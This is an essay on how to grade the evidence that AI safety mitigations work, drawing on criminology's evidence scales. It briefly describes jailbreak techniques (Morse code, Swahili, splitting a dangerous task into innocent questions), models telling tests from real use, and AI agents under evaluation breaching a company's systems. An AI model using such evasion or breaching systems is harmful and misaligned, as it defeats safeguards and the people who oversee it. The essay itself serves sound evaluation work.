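# Grading the evidence that AI safety mitigations work

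## What it means to say that a mitigation works

An AI safety mitigation is a measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. AI companies make claims about their mitigations, such as "this filter stops the model from giving weapons advice". Grading the evidence for such a claim means rating, by rules fixed in advance, how strongly the available studies support it. Criminologists have graded crime-prevention programmes this way since the 1990s, but AI safety has no comparable scale in general use.

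The claim about the filter is about cause and effect. It means that people get less weapons advice from the model than they would have if the developer had left the filter out. The unseen situation, in which the mitigation is absent, is called the counterfactual.

Suppose users send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and the filter blocks 950. The developer can truthfully report a block rate of 95%. But developers also train their models to refuse such requests, and with the filter switched off this model might have refused 960 and answered 40. If 5 answers still get out with the filter on, the filter has prevented 35 answers, not 950. That reduces the number of answers by seven-eighths, which may be well worth having, but the filter hasn't stopped the model from giving weapons advice, since 5 users still received some. These numbers also don't show whether the filter reduced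 the number of attacks, because some of the 35 users who were denied an answer could have found the same material in a library.

### Filters, red-teaming and monitoring

Three mitigations will serve as test cases. The first is the filter, which blocks or removes harmful material, as a spam filter does with email. An AI filter can act on the text a model learns from, the requests users type or the answers the model returns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes training-data filters that drop documents containing certain keywords and others that use a smaller trained model to recognise risky content.

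Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to measure or fix its weaknesses. A supermarket does something similar when it sends a young-looking shopper to buy beer and notes whether the cashier asks for identification. Testers of AI models have written forbidden requests in Morse code or Swahili, or split one dangerous task into several innocent-looking questions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

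Red-teaming is hard to classify as a mitigation because finding an attack does not itself prevent harm. Any benefit comes from what the developer does with the findings. AI developers often train the model on the successful attacks so that it learns to resist them, a method known as adversarial training. They also use red teams to find out whether other mitigations hold. "The filter survived red-teaming" is a claim about the filter, so evidence for it is not evidence that red-teaming makes the product safer, or vice versa. Showing that red-teaming improves safety would require a comparison with a product whose developer had not red-teamed it or had ignored the findings.

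Monitoring means watching a system or its users during operation to detect harmful behaviour and respond to it. For example, a bank monitors card payments and freezes a card that is used in Leeds and then in Lisbon ten minutes later. The operator of an AI system can monitor users' requests, the model's answers, its internal computations and its "chain of thought", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Detecting harmful behaviour may lead to a log entry, a warning to a human reviewer or a shutdown.

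The line between monitoring and filtering is not sharp, and Bengio and colleagues list content filters under "monitoring and control". It is still useful to distinguish them, because a filter decides about one piece of material, whereas monitoring follows conduct and prevents nothing, however high its detection rate, unless a person or an automatic process acts on the alerts.

### Street lighting after a bad year

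An example from criminology shows how a claim about a mitigation can go wrong. Suppose a housing estate usually has about 80 burglaries a year, but one year it has 120. After residents complain, the council installs brighter street lights, and there are 85 burglaries the following year. That is close to the usual number, but the council will be tempted to announce that the lights worked because burglary fell by 29% from the bad year.

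Unusually bad years for burglary tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Councils are most likely to act just after a bad year, so they will tend to see improvement even after useless measures. A fall in burglaries could also have another cause, such as the arrest of two prolific burglars.

The counterfactual here is the number of burglaries that estate would have had in the second year under the old lights. Nobody can observe that number, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for instance from a similar estate nearby that kept its old lights. The new lights look ineffective if burglaries there fell from 118 to 84 over the same two years, and quite effective if they stayed at 118.

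Internal validity is how well a study shows that the mitigation, and nothing else, caused the measured difference. The council's before-and-after figures have little internal validity, while the comparison with a second estate has more. External validity is how far a result holds for other systems, users, places and times. Even a flawless study of this one estate would not show whether lights help in a town where burglaries happen in the afternoon.

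In the AI counterpart, a company finds 120 conversations in one month in which its chatbot gave weapons advice. It adds a filter, and the next month it finds 85. The filter may have caused the drop. But the first month's count may have been high because of one "jailbreak" (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's refusals) that spread on a forum and then fell out of use. The company may also have replaced the model in the same week it added the filter, or changed how it searches for these conversations.

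The company could easily design a much better study by running the same set of requests through the same model twice, once with the filter on and once with it off. If there are enough requests to average out the randomness in the model's answers, little besides the filter can explain a difference in the results.

External validity remains weak because the test includes only requests that the evaluator happened to think of. Bengio and colleagues report research in which chatbots were more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data, so a good result in English may not carry over to Swahili. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict risk in use, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

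*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) plots how often "prompt injection" attacks, inputs written to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell somewhat over the period, though attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The fall is encouraging, but the figures come from developers and compare different models from several companies. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, so the trend can't show how much adversarial training or filters contributed.

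Whether a safeguard "works" also depends on whether we count attempts or attackers. If the ten attempts were independent, which real attacks are not, a 50% chance of at least one success would correspond to about a 7% chance per attempt. A developer could say that the safeguards stop 93% of attempts, and a critic could say that they fail against half of the attackers who try ten times.

### Why grading matters now

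The second key update to the International AI Safety Report, published in November 2025, concluded that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards and risk-management measures "remains uncertain". Governments commissioned the report series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The update gave two reasons for the uncertainty. Developers build and release models so quickly that evaluators struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data, and there are too few shared metrics. The full report of February 2026 again named limited evidence on effectiveness across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and added that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

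A safeguard whose effectiveness is uncertain may still work. The 2026 report lists 17 technical safeguards in a table and gives a rough verdict on most of them. Bengio and colleagues call content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. They call sandboxing, which cuts an AI agent off from the outside world, "effective", and say that data curation "can be useful". They also call chain-of-thought monitoring "effective", but say it can be unreliable.

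These adjectives may all be right, but the table gives no rule for when to add "very", and a reader cannot tell whether the word is based on ten independent field studies or on one company's test of its own product. The nearest thing to a rating in the November update is an asterisk in the reference list, which marks sources published by an AI company and preprints with at least half their authors employed by one. Because the asterisk shows who did an evaluation but not how, it is a modest start toward an evidence scale.

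The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, later reached a similar conclusion. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary commitments, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. This finding concerns governance rather than technical safeguards such as filters and monitors, but when a law requires a safeguard, uncertainty about whether the safeguard works makes it uncertain whether the law works.

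In September the panel turned to safeguards, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities, and left open whether today's designs will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. A single breach refutes the claim that such a breach could not happen, but it does not show how often the safeguards fail or how many breaches they had prevented.

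The most recent statement comes from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are "poorly understood". Two weeks earlier, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

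Governments are considering whether to demand evidence for safety claims, but the experts who advise them cannot say how good the existing evidence is. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave people exposed. A mitigation that failed good tests calls for a different decision from one that nobody has tested properly. Grading the evidence can tell the two apart, although it cannot produce the missing studies.

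### Why criminology is a useful comparison

When the UN panel released its findings in September, one of its members, Qinghua Lu, named aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields with practices that AI could adapt. There is a fair case for adding criminology. Medicine has the most developed methods for grading evidence, but, unlike crime prevention, it doesn't target opponents who deliberately change tactics. Burglars respond to new lights by moving to the next street, which criminologists call displacement, or by coming earlier in the day. AI developers also face opponents who adapt, in what Bengio and colleagues call a "cat and mouse" game of patches and new attacks. An evaluation that ignores this adaptation will overstate how well a mitigation works.

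Rare harms also make evaluation difficult in both crime prevention and AI safety. Most housing estates have no murders in most years, so a year without one is almost no evidence that a murder prevention scheme works. The worst harms that AI mitigations are meant to prevent, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are even rarer. Evaluators in both fields therefore measure more common events that they hope are related, such as assaults on the estate or bad answers in a test.

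Police forces and charities have often assessed programmes that they themselves ran, when their budgets and reputations depended on the results. AI developers also test their own filters and choose what to publish. Criminologists have had to build their scales for grading evidence under these conditions. The Maryland scale of 1997 rates a study by how well its design isolates cause and effect. EMMIE, a later British framework, also covers how, where and at what cost a measure works.

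The comparison with crime prevention fails in two places. One of them makes AI mitigations easier to test, because software can be copied exactly. A council can't run the same housing estate through the same year twice, so criminologists spend much of their effort looking for a second estate that is similar enough. A developer can have two identical models in a minute, but can't copy the people who use them. To learn how attackers behave when there is no filter, a company would have to give real users a model without one, and hardly anyone would want that experiment for weapons advice.

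The other difference is that AI systems change within months, which makes mitigations harder to evaluate. A street light installed this year will be much the same in five years, and so will the street. The Frontier Model Forum expects some of its members' mitigations to become less effective or need updating as the technology develops, and the AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. A model can also be retired before a careful study of it is finished. A rating for an AI mitigation therefore has to include the version of the system and the date of the test, which ratings of street lighting can mostly omit.

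## The scales criminologists use

In 1996 the US Congress ordered an independent review of the crime-prevention programmes that the Department of Justice helps fund. A team at the University of Maryland carried out the review, with six months to judge more than 500 evaluations of uneven quality. *Preventing Crime* (Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues, 1998) summarises the results and the five-level scale the team devised to reach them. Evaluators in other fields have since borrowed the scale, and much of what later scales added addresses its weaknesses.

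### Five levels and four threats

The Maryland scale rates a study's internal validity. Raters look mainly at how well the study controls for other possible causes of a change in crime. They also consider measurement error, for instance from people who drop out before the last interview, and whether the study was large enough to detect a real effect. Sherman and colleagues name four threats to a conclusion about cause and effect: causal direction, history, chance and selection. Each step up the scale removes one of them. The council with the new street lights could face all four.

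A level 1 study finds a correlation between a programme and crime at a single point in time. Suppose a researcher finds more burglary on brightly lit streets than on dark ones. The lights may help burglars see what they are doing, but the council may also have put the lights where burglary was already bad. A level 1 study cannot rule out this problem of causal direction or any of the other three threats.

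At level 2 the researcher can see that the programme came first, as in the council's before-and-after figures, so the fall in burglary can't have caused the lights. But the weather or the job market may also have changed between the two years, a threat that the Maryland team calls history. A study can also reach level 2 by using a comparison group that nobody has shown to be comparable, although that alone would not settle whether the programme came first.

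Level 3 requires a comparison between similar places, one with the programme and one without, such as the lit estate and its neighbour. A cold winter or a factory closure should affect burglary on both estates, so history no longer explains a difference between them. Gill and Spriggs (2005) aimed for this level when they evaluated a set of closed-circuit television (CCTV) projects. Welsh and Farrington (2002) required roughly this level for their review of CCTV studies, including only evaluations that measured crime before and after installation in both a camera area and a comparable control area.

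With only two estates, however, a single local event can decide the result, such as the arrest of the most active burglars on the estate with new lights. The Maryland team classes such events as chance, using the word more narrowly than people usually do. A level 4 study deals with them by comparing many places and adjusting for their differences. Among 20 estates with new lights and 20 without, a few will lose their most active burglars in any given year, but probably about as many in each group.

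Selection can still bias the results of a level 4 study. Perhaps the estates that got lights had active residents' associations, which had lobbied for the lights and were also persuading people to lock their windows. Burglary would then have fallen faster on those estates even without the lights. A level 5 study removes this source of bias by assigning the programme at random. If the council draws lots among 40 estates, the active associations should be split fairly evenly between the estates with lights and those without. One level 5 study tested the mentoring scheme of Big Brothers/Big Sisters of America, a charity that pairs children with adult volunteers, and found substantially less drug abuse among the children with mentors.

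Random assignment protects a study against bias only if the researchers carry it out properly. The *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016), which the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth wrote for reviews of British economic policy, therefore scores each study's method and execution separately. A randomised trial scores 5 for execution if randomisation produced similar groups, dropouts did not distort the comparison and the control group was not exposed to the treatment. One severe failure lowers the score to 4, and two or more lower it to 3. An evaluation of Preparing for Life, an Irish programme for new parents, met none of the three conditions.

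The centre also made the levels stricter. It places a plain before-and-after comparison at level 1, whereas the Maryland team would have put it at level 2. So the meaning of "a level 2 study" depends on which version of the scale the rater used.

### From levels to verdicts

A policymaker deciding whether to fund a programme needs to know if it works, and one study rarely settles that. Sherman and colleagues sorted programmes into four groups by a fixed rule. A programme "works" if at least two studies at level 3 or above, with tests of statistical significance, found it effective and most of the remaining evidence agrees. It "doesn't work" if the same amount of evidence found it ineffective. It is "promising" if one study at level 3 or above found it effective and most of the other evidence agrees. All other programmes are "unknown".

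Under this rule, extra police patrols in high-crime "hot spots" were classed as working, and Drug Abuse Resistance Education, a course that uniformed officers taught in American schools, was classed as not working. The mentoring scheme was rated only "promising" despite its level 5 experiment, because evaluations of other mentoring programmes had not found the same benefit. The best study of a "promising" programme can therefore be stronger than the best study of one that "works".

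The team considered a stricter rule that would have required two level 5 studies, and agreement from most of the other evidence, for a verdict. They rejected it because it would have left them with very little to tell Congress. They described their choice as a middle road between reaching a few conclusions with great certainty and reaching many with hardly any certainty.

That is a reasonable choice for a government that will spend the money anyway, but level 3 studies do not rule out two threats to validity, and repetition helps with only one of them. The police might happen to jail the busiest burglars on the lit estate during one study, but they are unlikely to do so in both. But if both councils gave lights to estates with active residents' associations, both studies will exaggerate the benefit, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The rule also sets no minimum size for the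 effect, so a programme that reliably prevents one burglary in a hundred could qualify as working. The team barely considered costs and side effects, because Congress had given it neither the time nor the mandate to study them.

The weakest part of the system, by the review's own account, was that it had no standard way to rate external validity. In the review's example, a programme that reduces child abuse among white teenage mothers in the countryside might or might not do the same among African-American mothers in an inner city. The best way to find out is to test it there. Researchers had tested one home-visiting programme in both kinds of population, and it worked in both. Only many tests in many settings can show how far a result extends, and none of the programmes in the review had been tested that widely. The verdict "works" therefore covers only settings similar to those of the original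 studies, which readers can easily miss when they see a programme's name on a list.

### CrimeSolutions and its change of method

The Department of Justice later set up a permanent registry, CrimeSolutions, a public website that had ratings of more than 150 programmes at its launch (Police Magazine, 2011). The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, runs the rating process but has stopped updating the pages that explain it.

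CrimeSolutions' *How We Rate Programs* (2025) describes ten steps. Staff search journals and databases for programmes, drop those outside the registry's scope and collect the evaluations. A programme needs at least one study with a comparison group, randomised or not, published in 2000 or later. A senior researcher then picks the most rigorous studies, based on factors such as design, sample size and the evaluator's independence, and selects the outcomes to rate. At least two trained reviewers score the studies, and software turns their scores into ratings. The last step is to review the programme again when new evidence appears.

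The reviewers ask whether the programme has a clear and plausible account of why it should reduce crime, and whether staff delivered it as planned, which evaluators call fidelity. The Maryland scale leaves out both questions. A disappointing trial of a mentoring scheme is weak evidence against mentoring if half the mentors never turned up.

Until 2025 each programme received a single rating, based on no more than three studies. CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025* explains how reviewers put every study into one of five classes:

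- Class 1: very rigorous, with a significant benefit
- Class 2: somewhat less rigorous, with a significant benefit
- Class 3: very rigorous, with significant harm
- Class 4: very rigorous, with no significant effect
- Class 5: too weak or too poorly reported to show cause and effect

A lookup table converted the classes into a rating, and some of its entries are surprising. A programme with one Class 1 study and one Class 4 study was rated "effective", even though the two studies were equally rigorous and disagreed. A single Class 3 study led to a rating of "ineffective", even alongside two Class 1 studies, so that rating covered both programmes that had no effect and programmes that did harm.

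The registry's reviewers found the evidence inconclusive for 42% of the programmes they examined. They rated 13% of the rest effective, 60% promising and 27% ineffective, so only about 8 in every 100 reviewed programmes earned the top rating.

For programmes rated since March 2025, the registry gives a separate rating to each outcome, such as arrests, drug use or school attendance. The four ratings are now effective, promising, ineffective and negative effects. Programmes rated earlier keep their single ratings.

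Two examples from the Maryland team's own material support the change. Sherman and colleagues cite a study in which metal detectors reduced the number of weapons that pupils carried into school but did not reduce assaults. They also describe Job Corps, a residential training scheme for young people, which reduced arrests for serious crimes but raised arrests for minor and traffic offences. A single rating for either programme would mislead some readers. With separate ratings, a head teacher worried about guns and one worried about fist fights can draw different conclusions from the metal-detector study, as they should.

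Single ratings had also drawn criticism of the registry. The Trace (2021), a news site that covers gun violence, reported a dispute over a "no effects" rating for the Bronx Defenders, a public defenders' office in New York. The researchers who evaluated the office had read their results more favourably. The economist Jennifer Doleac told the site that programs with mixed or insufficient evidence should get a label such as "more research needed" instead of being rated ineffective.

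Rating by outcome solves the problem of mixed results but only partly solves that of insufficient ones. CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings* (2025) uses the example of an invented programme with two studies of arrests. Reviewers first average similar measures within each study, so that a study with four measures of arrest doesn't count four times. They then pool the studies, giving more weight to the more precise one, and check whether the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true effect, includes zero.

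The page gives two versions of this calculation, with slightly different figures for the precision of the studies. The first gives a pooled effect of 0.284 (interval 0.002 to 0.566), which counts as significant. The second gives 0.296 (interval −0.009 to 0.601), which isn't significant because the interval includes zero. If the studies were good enough, the first result would be rated "effective" and the second "ineffective", even though the second estimated benefit is slightly larger. A fair description of both would be a probable benefit of very uncertain size.

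The quality cutoff also leaves a gap. On the same page, an "effective" rating requires an average quality score above 2.1 out of 3, and a "promising" rating requires a score below 2.1. The page's sample programme scores exactly 2.10, so it qualifies for neither rating.

Rating outcomes separately also gives a useless programme more chances to earn a favourable rating by luck. Suppose evaluators test such a programme on ten unrelated outcomes. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The people who run the programme could then truthfully advertise a favourable rating from a government registry. Averaging similar measures reduces the problem, since ten ways of counting arrests produce one rating, but the published method doesn't correct for the number of different outcomes. It also helps that the senior researcher chooses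 outcomes to fit the programme's goals, but the studies' results are already in print by then. It would be safer for a rater to name the outcome that matters before looking at any results.

### When registries disagree

CrimeSolutions is one of several American registries, and a programme's rating depends partly on the registry. Fagan and Buchanan (2016), in *What Works in Crime Prevention?*, compared it with Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, which covers programmes for young people, and with a federal registry of programmes on mental health and drug use. They report that programmes rated effective in one registry often lack that rating in another, which they attribute to differences in criteria and review procedures. They warn that the less demanding registries may recommend programmes that are unlikely to reduce crime. Public funding increasingly depends on whether a programme appears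 in such a registry.

Denise Gottfredson, who co-wrote the Maryland report, replied in the same journal with *Why Registries Matter* (2016). She points out that the Society for Prevention Research had written common standards more than a decade earlier because the lists were giving conflicting advice. The lists continued to conflict after the standards were written. One explanation she takes from Fagan and Buchanan is political pressure to offer communities a wide range of options, which gives a registry a reason to require only weak evidence.

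Ratings also differ across countries and decades. In 1998 Sherman and colleagues listed Neighbourhood Watch, in which residents look out for suspicious activity and report it to the police, among programmes that don't work. The College of Policing's *Crime reduction toolkit*, a website for British police forces and their partners, currently reports an "overall reduction" in crime from it and rates the evidence as strong. Boot camps for offenders have moved from "doesn't work" to "mixed findings". The two sources broadly agree on Scared Straight, which takes young offenders to visit adult prisons. Sherman and colleagues found that it failed and might increase crime, and the toolkit reports an overall increase, with evidence rated as very strong.

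New studies may account for part of the change on Neighbourhood Watch, but the scheme may also work in some places and fail in others. The Maryland team noted that it did worst in high-crime areas, where few residents volunteered. Gloria Laycock, a crime scientist at University College London, makes a similar point in *The online tool helping police reduce crime*, an article from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. She suggests that the scheme might be very effective in a small, affluent village and useless in an inner-city community whose residents would never think of phoning the police. If she is right, no single verdict on Neighbourhood Watch can be correct for every area, even if it is based on many level 5 studies.

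### EMMIE and the black box

Laycock's colleagues built a rating scale around this problem. It grew out of realist evaluation, an approach whose supporters object that a trial can treat a programme as a "black box", with researchers measuring its effect on crime but learning little about how it produced that effect. Such a trial may be enough to show that the programme worked once, but anyone who wants to use it elsewhere needs to know what made it work and whether the new place has the same conditions.

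Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015), in *Introducing EMMIE*, illustrate the objection with cameras in car parks. Cameras might help the police catch thieves in the act and lock them up. They might make thieves fear being caught, or they might remind drivers to lock their cars. Each mechanism needs different conditions. Hidden cameras could still catch a thief but wouldn't remind drivers to lock their cars. Each mechanism would also produce different evidence. If the operators never identified an offender on film, arrests cannot be the reason thefts fell.

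This is a strong argument against relying on trials alone, but it doesn't make trials dispensable. A plausible mechanism is no proof of an effect, and Scared Straight had a very plausible one. Nor do the authors ask anyone to give up measuring effects. They want evaluators to report four more things alongside the effect, and the initials of all five make up the name:

- Effect: whether crime rose or fell, and by how much
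- Mechanism: how the measure produces its effect
- Moderators: the circumstances in which it works better or worse
- Implementation: what people have to do to put it into practice
- Economics: what it costs, and what it saves

Unlike the Maryland scale, EMMIE grades systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the studies on a question. Its developers think it would also suit single studies with slight changes. A rater records what the review found on each dimension and separately grades, from 0 to 4, how well the review dealt with it. On mechanism, a review scores 0 if it never mentions how the measure might work, 1 for a broad statement of the theory, 2 for a detailed account drawn from the literature or from practitioners, 3 for precise predictions, and 4 only if it tests the theory against data. The grade for effect depends on how many of six safeguards the reviewers used, such as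 a thorough search for studies and a check for bias.

The result is a profile of five grades, and Johnson and colleagues advise against adding them up. A police chief who already knows that hot-spot patrols reduce crime may care most about implementation, such as how many officers to send and for how long, and a total would hide that grade.

Keeping findings apart from grades also prevents a common confusion between weak evidence and mixed results. The College of Policing lists firearm laws with an "overall reduction" in crime but low-quality evidence, and zero-tolerance policing with "mixed findings" on very strong evidence. The two might score similarly on a single scale from good to bad, but firearm laws need better research, while more research of the same kind on zero-tolerance policing would probably give another mixed answer.

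EMMIE's grades measure how careful the reviewers were, so an excellent review of poor studies can still score well. A high grade for mechanism doesn't mean that the proposed mechanism is real, because a review that tests a theory and refutes it can also score 4. EMMIE also has little to grade where few systematic reviews exist.

The team applied EMMIE to crime prevention in *How Strong is the Evidence-Base for Crime Reduction Professionals?* (Tompson, Belur and colleagues, 2021), grading 70 systematic reviews published between 1975 and 2015, each about a single measure. They found the reporting on effect reasonably strong, especially in reviews from Cochrane and Campbell, two international networks that set standards for such work. Evidence on mechanisms, moderators, implementation and costs was largely absent.

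The verdict on effect was more favourable than in an earlier presentation. *Trawling the research base for the Crime Reduction online toolkit* (Tompson, Belur and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides for a European police training conference, described the evidence as "generally weak on effect". The slides covered a broader collection of 328 reviews, which may explain the difference. The gaps elsewhere exist partly because reviewers can't summarise what the original studies didn't measure.

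### GRADE and the adapted form

GRADE, a scale used in medicine, combines some of these features. An international group of researchers began developing it around 2000. Raters use it to grade the certainty of the whole body of evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or "indirectness", meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from the ones in question. They can also raise it, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

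Suppose several good trials show that a drug lowers blood pressure in middle-aged men, and a doctor wants to know whether it prevents strokes in women over 80. Raters using GRADE might lower the certainty of the evidence from high to low for indirectness, because the trials studied different patients and a different outcome. Another doctor can read that reason and disagree with it. Indirectness is largely a matter of external validity, which the Maryland team had no standard way to rate, so Johnson and colleagues understate what GRADE covers when they place it among guidelines that concentrate on internal validity.

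| Scale | What raters assess | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland scale | How well one study isolates cause and effect, from 1 to 5; a verdict on the programme follows from the count of good studies | External validity, size of effect, costs, who did the evaluation |
| CrimeSolutions since 2025 | Theory, delivery and design of each study; pooled effect for each outcome | Costs, studies without a comparison group, any correction for testing many outcomes |
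| EMMIE | How thoroughly a review covers effect, mechanism, moderators, implementation and economics | An overall verdict; the quality of the original studies, except indirectly |
| GRADE | Certainty of all the evidence on one outcome, with reasons for each change | How a treatment works and how to deliver it |

The form applied to AI mitigations in the following sections is new. It combines parts of these scales, and no agency has adopted or tested it. Its five design levels and four verdicts, including "unknown", come from the Maryland scale. Like CrimeSolutions since 2025, it gives a separate verdict for each outcome. It also gives the evaluator's independence its own rating, whereas CrimeSolutions considers independence only when choosing studies. It takes the profile format from EMMIE, so that a strong design can't cancel out a conflict of interest. It takes two things from GRADE: the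 practice of writing down a reason for every change, and the attention to indirect outcomes, which it adapts into a rating of how close a study came to measuring actual harm.

None of the four scales grades a study on how hard anyone tried to defeat the measure, though CrimeSolutions reviewers do ask, where relevant, whether a study checked if crime had merely moved elsewhere. For a filter that thousands of people are trying to get around, how hard the testers tried may matter as much as the study's design. The form therefore includes a rating for whether the tests were fixed in advance, adapted to the mitigation or took place in real use.

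## Writing the claim so that it can be graded

The first entry on the form is the claim, because a study can be strong evidence for one claim and irrelevant to another that sounds much like it. Many proposals for AI mitigations contain no claim that can be graded. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including reports, standards and draft laws. It sorted them by type, with testing and auditing the most common at 127, but did not rate how well any of them work. Many entries did not name the risk that the mitigation should reduce. A rater can't look for evidence on "Audit the model before release" without knowing whether the audit should prevent fraud, racial bias or a biological attack.

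### The six parts

A gradable claim specifies the mitigation and its version, the system, the users or attackers, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The table lists these details for an invented company's claim, which began as "our filter stops the model from giving weapons advice".

| Part | Loose sentence | Full claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation and version | "Our filter" | Output filter, version 3, at its default setting |
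| System | "the model" | Version 2 of the chatbot, used through its public app |
| Users or attackers | Missing | Novices: people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 |
| Outcome | "giving weapons advice" | The number of novices who get at least one answer that specialists judge useful for building a weapon; the filter cuts it by at least half |
| Comparison | Missing | The same chatbot with the filter off and its training to refuse left in place |
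| Period | Missing | The first 90 days after release |

Written out, the claim becomes:

> In the first 90 days after release, version 3 of the output filter, at its default setting, at least halves the number of novices who get useful weapons advice from version 2 of the chatbot through its public app, compared with leaving the filter off.

This would make a poor advertisement, but a study could show it to be false. It also sets a minimum size for the effect.

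The description of a novice comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and this one concerns an imaginary developer. It defines a "misuse attempt" just as narrowly, as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A rater could infer very little about a state weapons laboratory from good evidence for a claim about such people.

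Clymer and colleagues also separate three situations that companies can easily confuse: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. Suppose novices would carry out 2 successful attacks in a decade with no assistant, 10 with an unprotected one and 3 with a protected one. The company could correctly say that its safeguards prevent 70% of the attacks expected with an unprotected assistant, and a critic could correctly say that its product raises the number of attacks by half compared with no assistant. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product needs the critic's comparison, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift. The form uses the company's comparison because it grades mitigations.

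The period in the claim matters because safeguards become less effective as people find ways around them. In the example safety case, the developer has to show that risk will stay below its limit for the next month, because it allows itself a month to repair a failing safeguard. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary, and it would be too long for an attack that takes days. A grade on the form expires when the claim's period ends, unless someone repeats the test.

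The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* starts with a similar step. The institute asks developers to turn a usage policy, such as one forbidding users to carry out cyber attacks with a model, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such attacks. It also suggests naming the attackers and any assumptions. This is an improvement because it turns a rule for users into a test for safeguards. But on its own, a requirement to "prevent" attacks doesn't specify how much attacks must fall, compared with what, or over what period. A safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 would fail it just as one that stops none would.

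### Arrest in Minneapolis

Criminologists learned from an experiment on domestic violence what happens when a claim doesn't say which people it applies to. In the early 1980s, police in Minneapolis responded to minor domestic assaults by arresting the suspect, ordering one of the couple to leave, or giving advice, with the response chosen at random. Lawrence Sherman, who later led the Maryland review, and Richard Berk reported in 1984 that arrest cut repeat offences against the same victim by about half over six months.

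A federal task force cited the result that same year when recommending arrest as the preferred response, according to *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence*, a National Institute of Justice (2001) brief by Christopher Maxwell, Joel Garner and Jeffrey Fagan. More than half of American state legislatures made arrest mandatory for such assaults during the 1980s, partly because of the experiment. The experiment's evidence came from 314 incidents in one city, and Sherman and Berk had urged others to repeat the study.

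Replications in five other cities produced conflicting results. *Role of Arrest in Domestic Assault* (Dunford, Huizinga and Elliott, 1990) found no difference between arrest, separation and mediation in Omaha. The suspects' employment may explain part of the disagreement, since a man with a job may have more to lose. *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* (Sherman and Harris, 2014) reports that arrest consistently reduced repeat offending among employed suspects in the replications. Among unemployed suspects, it doubled repeat offending in some analyses and made no difference in another.

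Maxwell, Garner and Fagan pooled 4,032 cases from the five replications. By the victims' accounts, about 36% of arrested suspects offended again, compared with 48% of the others. In police records, the reductions were only 4 to 10%, small enough to be due to chance. The benefit was about the same in all five cities, and they found no sign that arrest made violence more likely. This casts some doubt on the split by employment, because if arrest backfired badly on the unemployed, it should have worked less well in Milwaukee, where only 47% of suspects had jobs, than in Colorado Springs, where 87% did. But comparing cities is a crude way to test effects on individuals, and Sherman and Harris cite a later pooled analysis that did confirm the split. The average benefit is modest, and the difference between employed and unemployed suspects is plausible but less settled than some accounts suggest.

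The length of the study mattered too. According to a summary from the NRCDV, an American resource centre on domestic violence, arrest deterred suspects at first in some cities, but the effect often faded within a year. Sherman and Harris followed 1,125 victims in Milwaukee for 23 years and found that those whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died, mostly from illness. Murder rates were identical in the two groups. A six-month study of repeat offending could not have detected this difference in deaths. It would still be rash to base a policy on the result, because the plausible range is 2% to 163%, nobody had predicted the increase, and Sherman and Harris ask for replications.

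"Arrest reduces domestic violence" was therefore too broad a claim for the evidence behind it, and "filters reduce misuse" probably is too. A filter may stop a bored teenager but lead a determined attacker to rephrase the request. Such differences between users are moderators in EMMIE's terms, and an evaluator should name the important ones before the test. Sherman and Harris ran 22 subgroup comparisons and found four significant differences. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one.

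### How close the outcome is to harm

The form's third rating, outcome directness, records how close a study came to measuring the harm people care about. The lowest grade, "proxy", is for test scores, such as the share of forbidden requests that a filter blocks. The middle grade, "intermediate", is for harmful behaviour in real use, such as users getting weapons advice from a chatbot. The highest grade, "harm", is for outcomes such as injuries or stolen money. In the Maryland review's metal-detector study, pupils carrying weapons counted as an intermediate outcome and assaults counted as harm.

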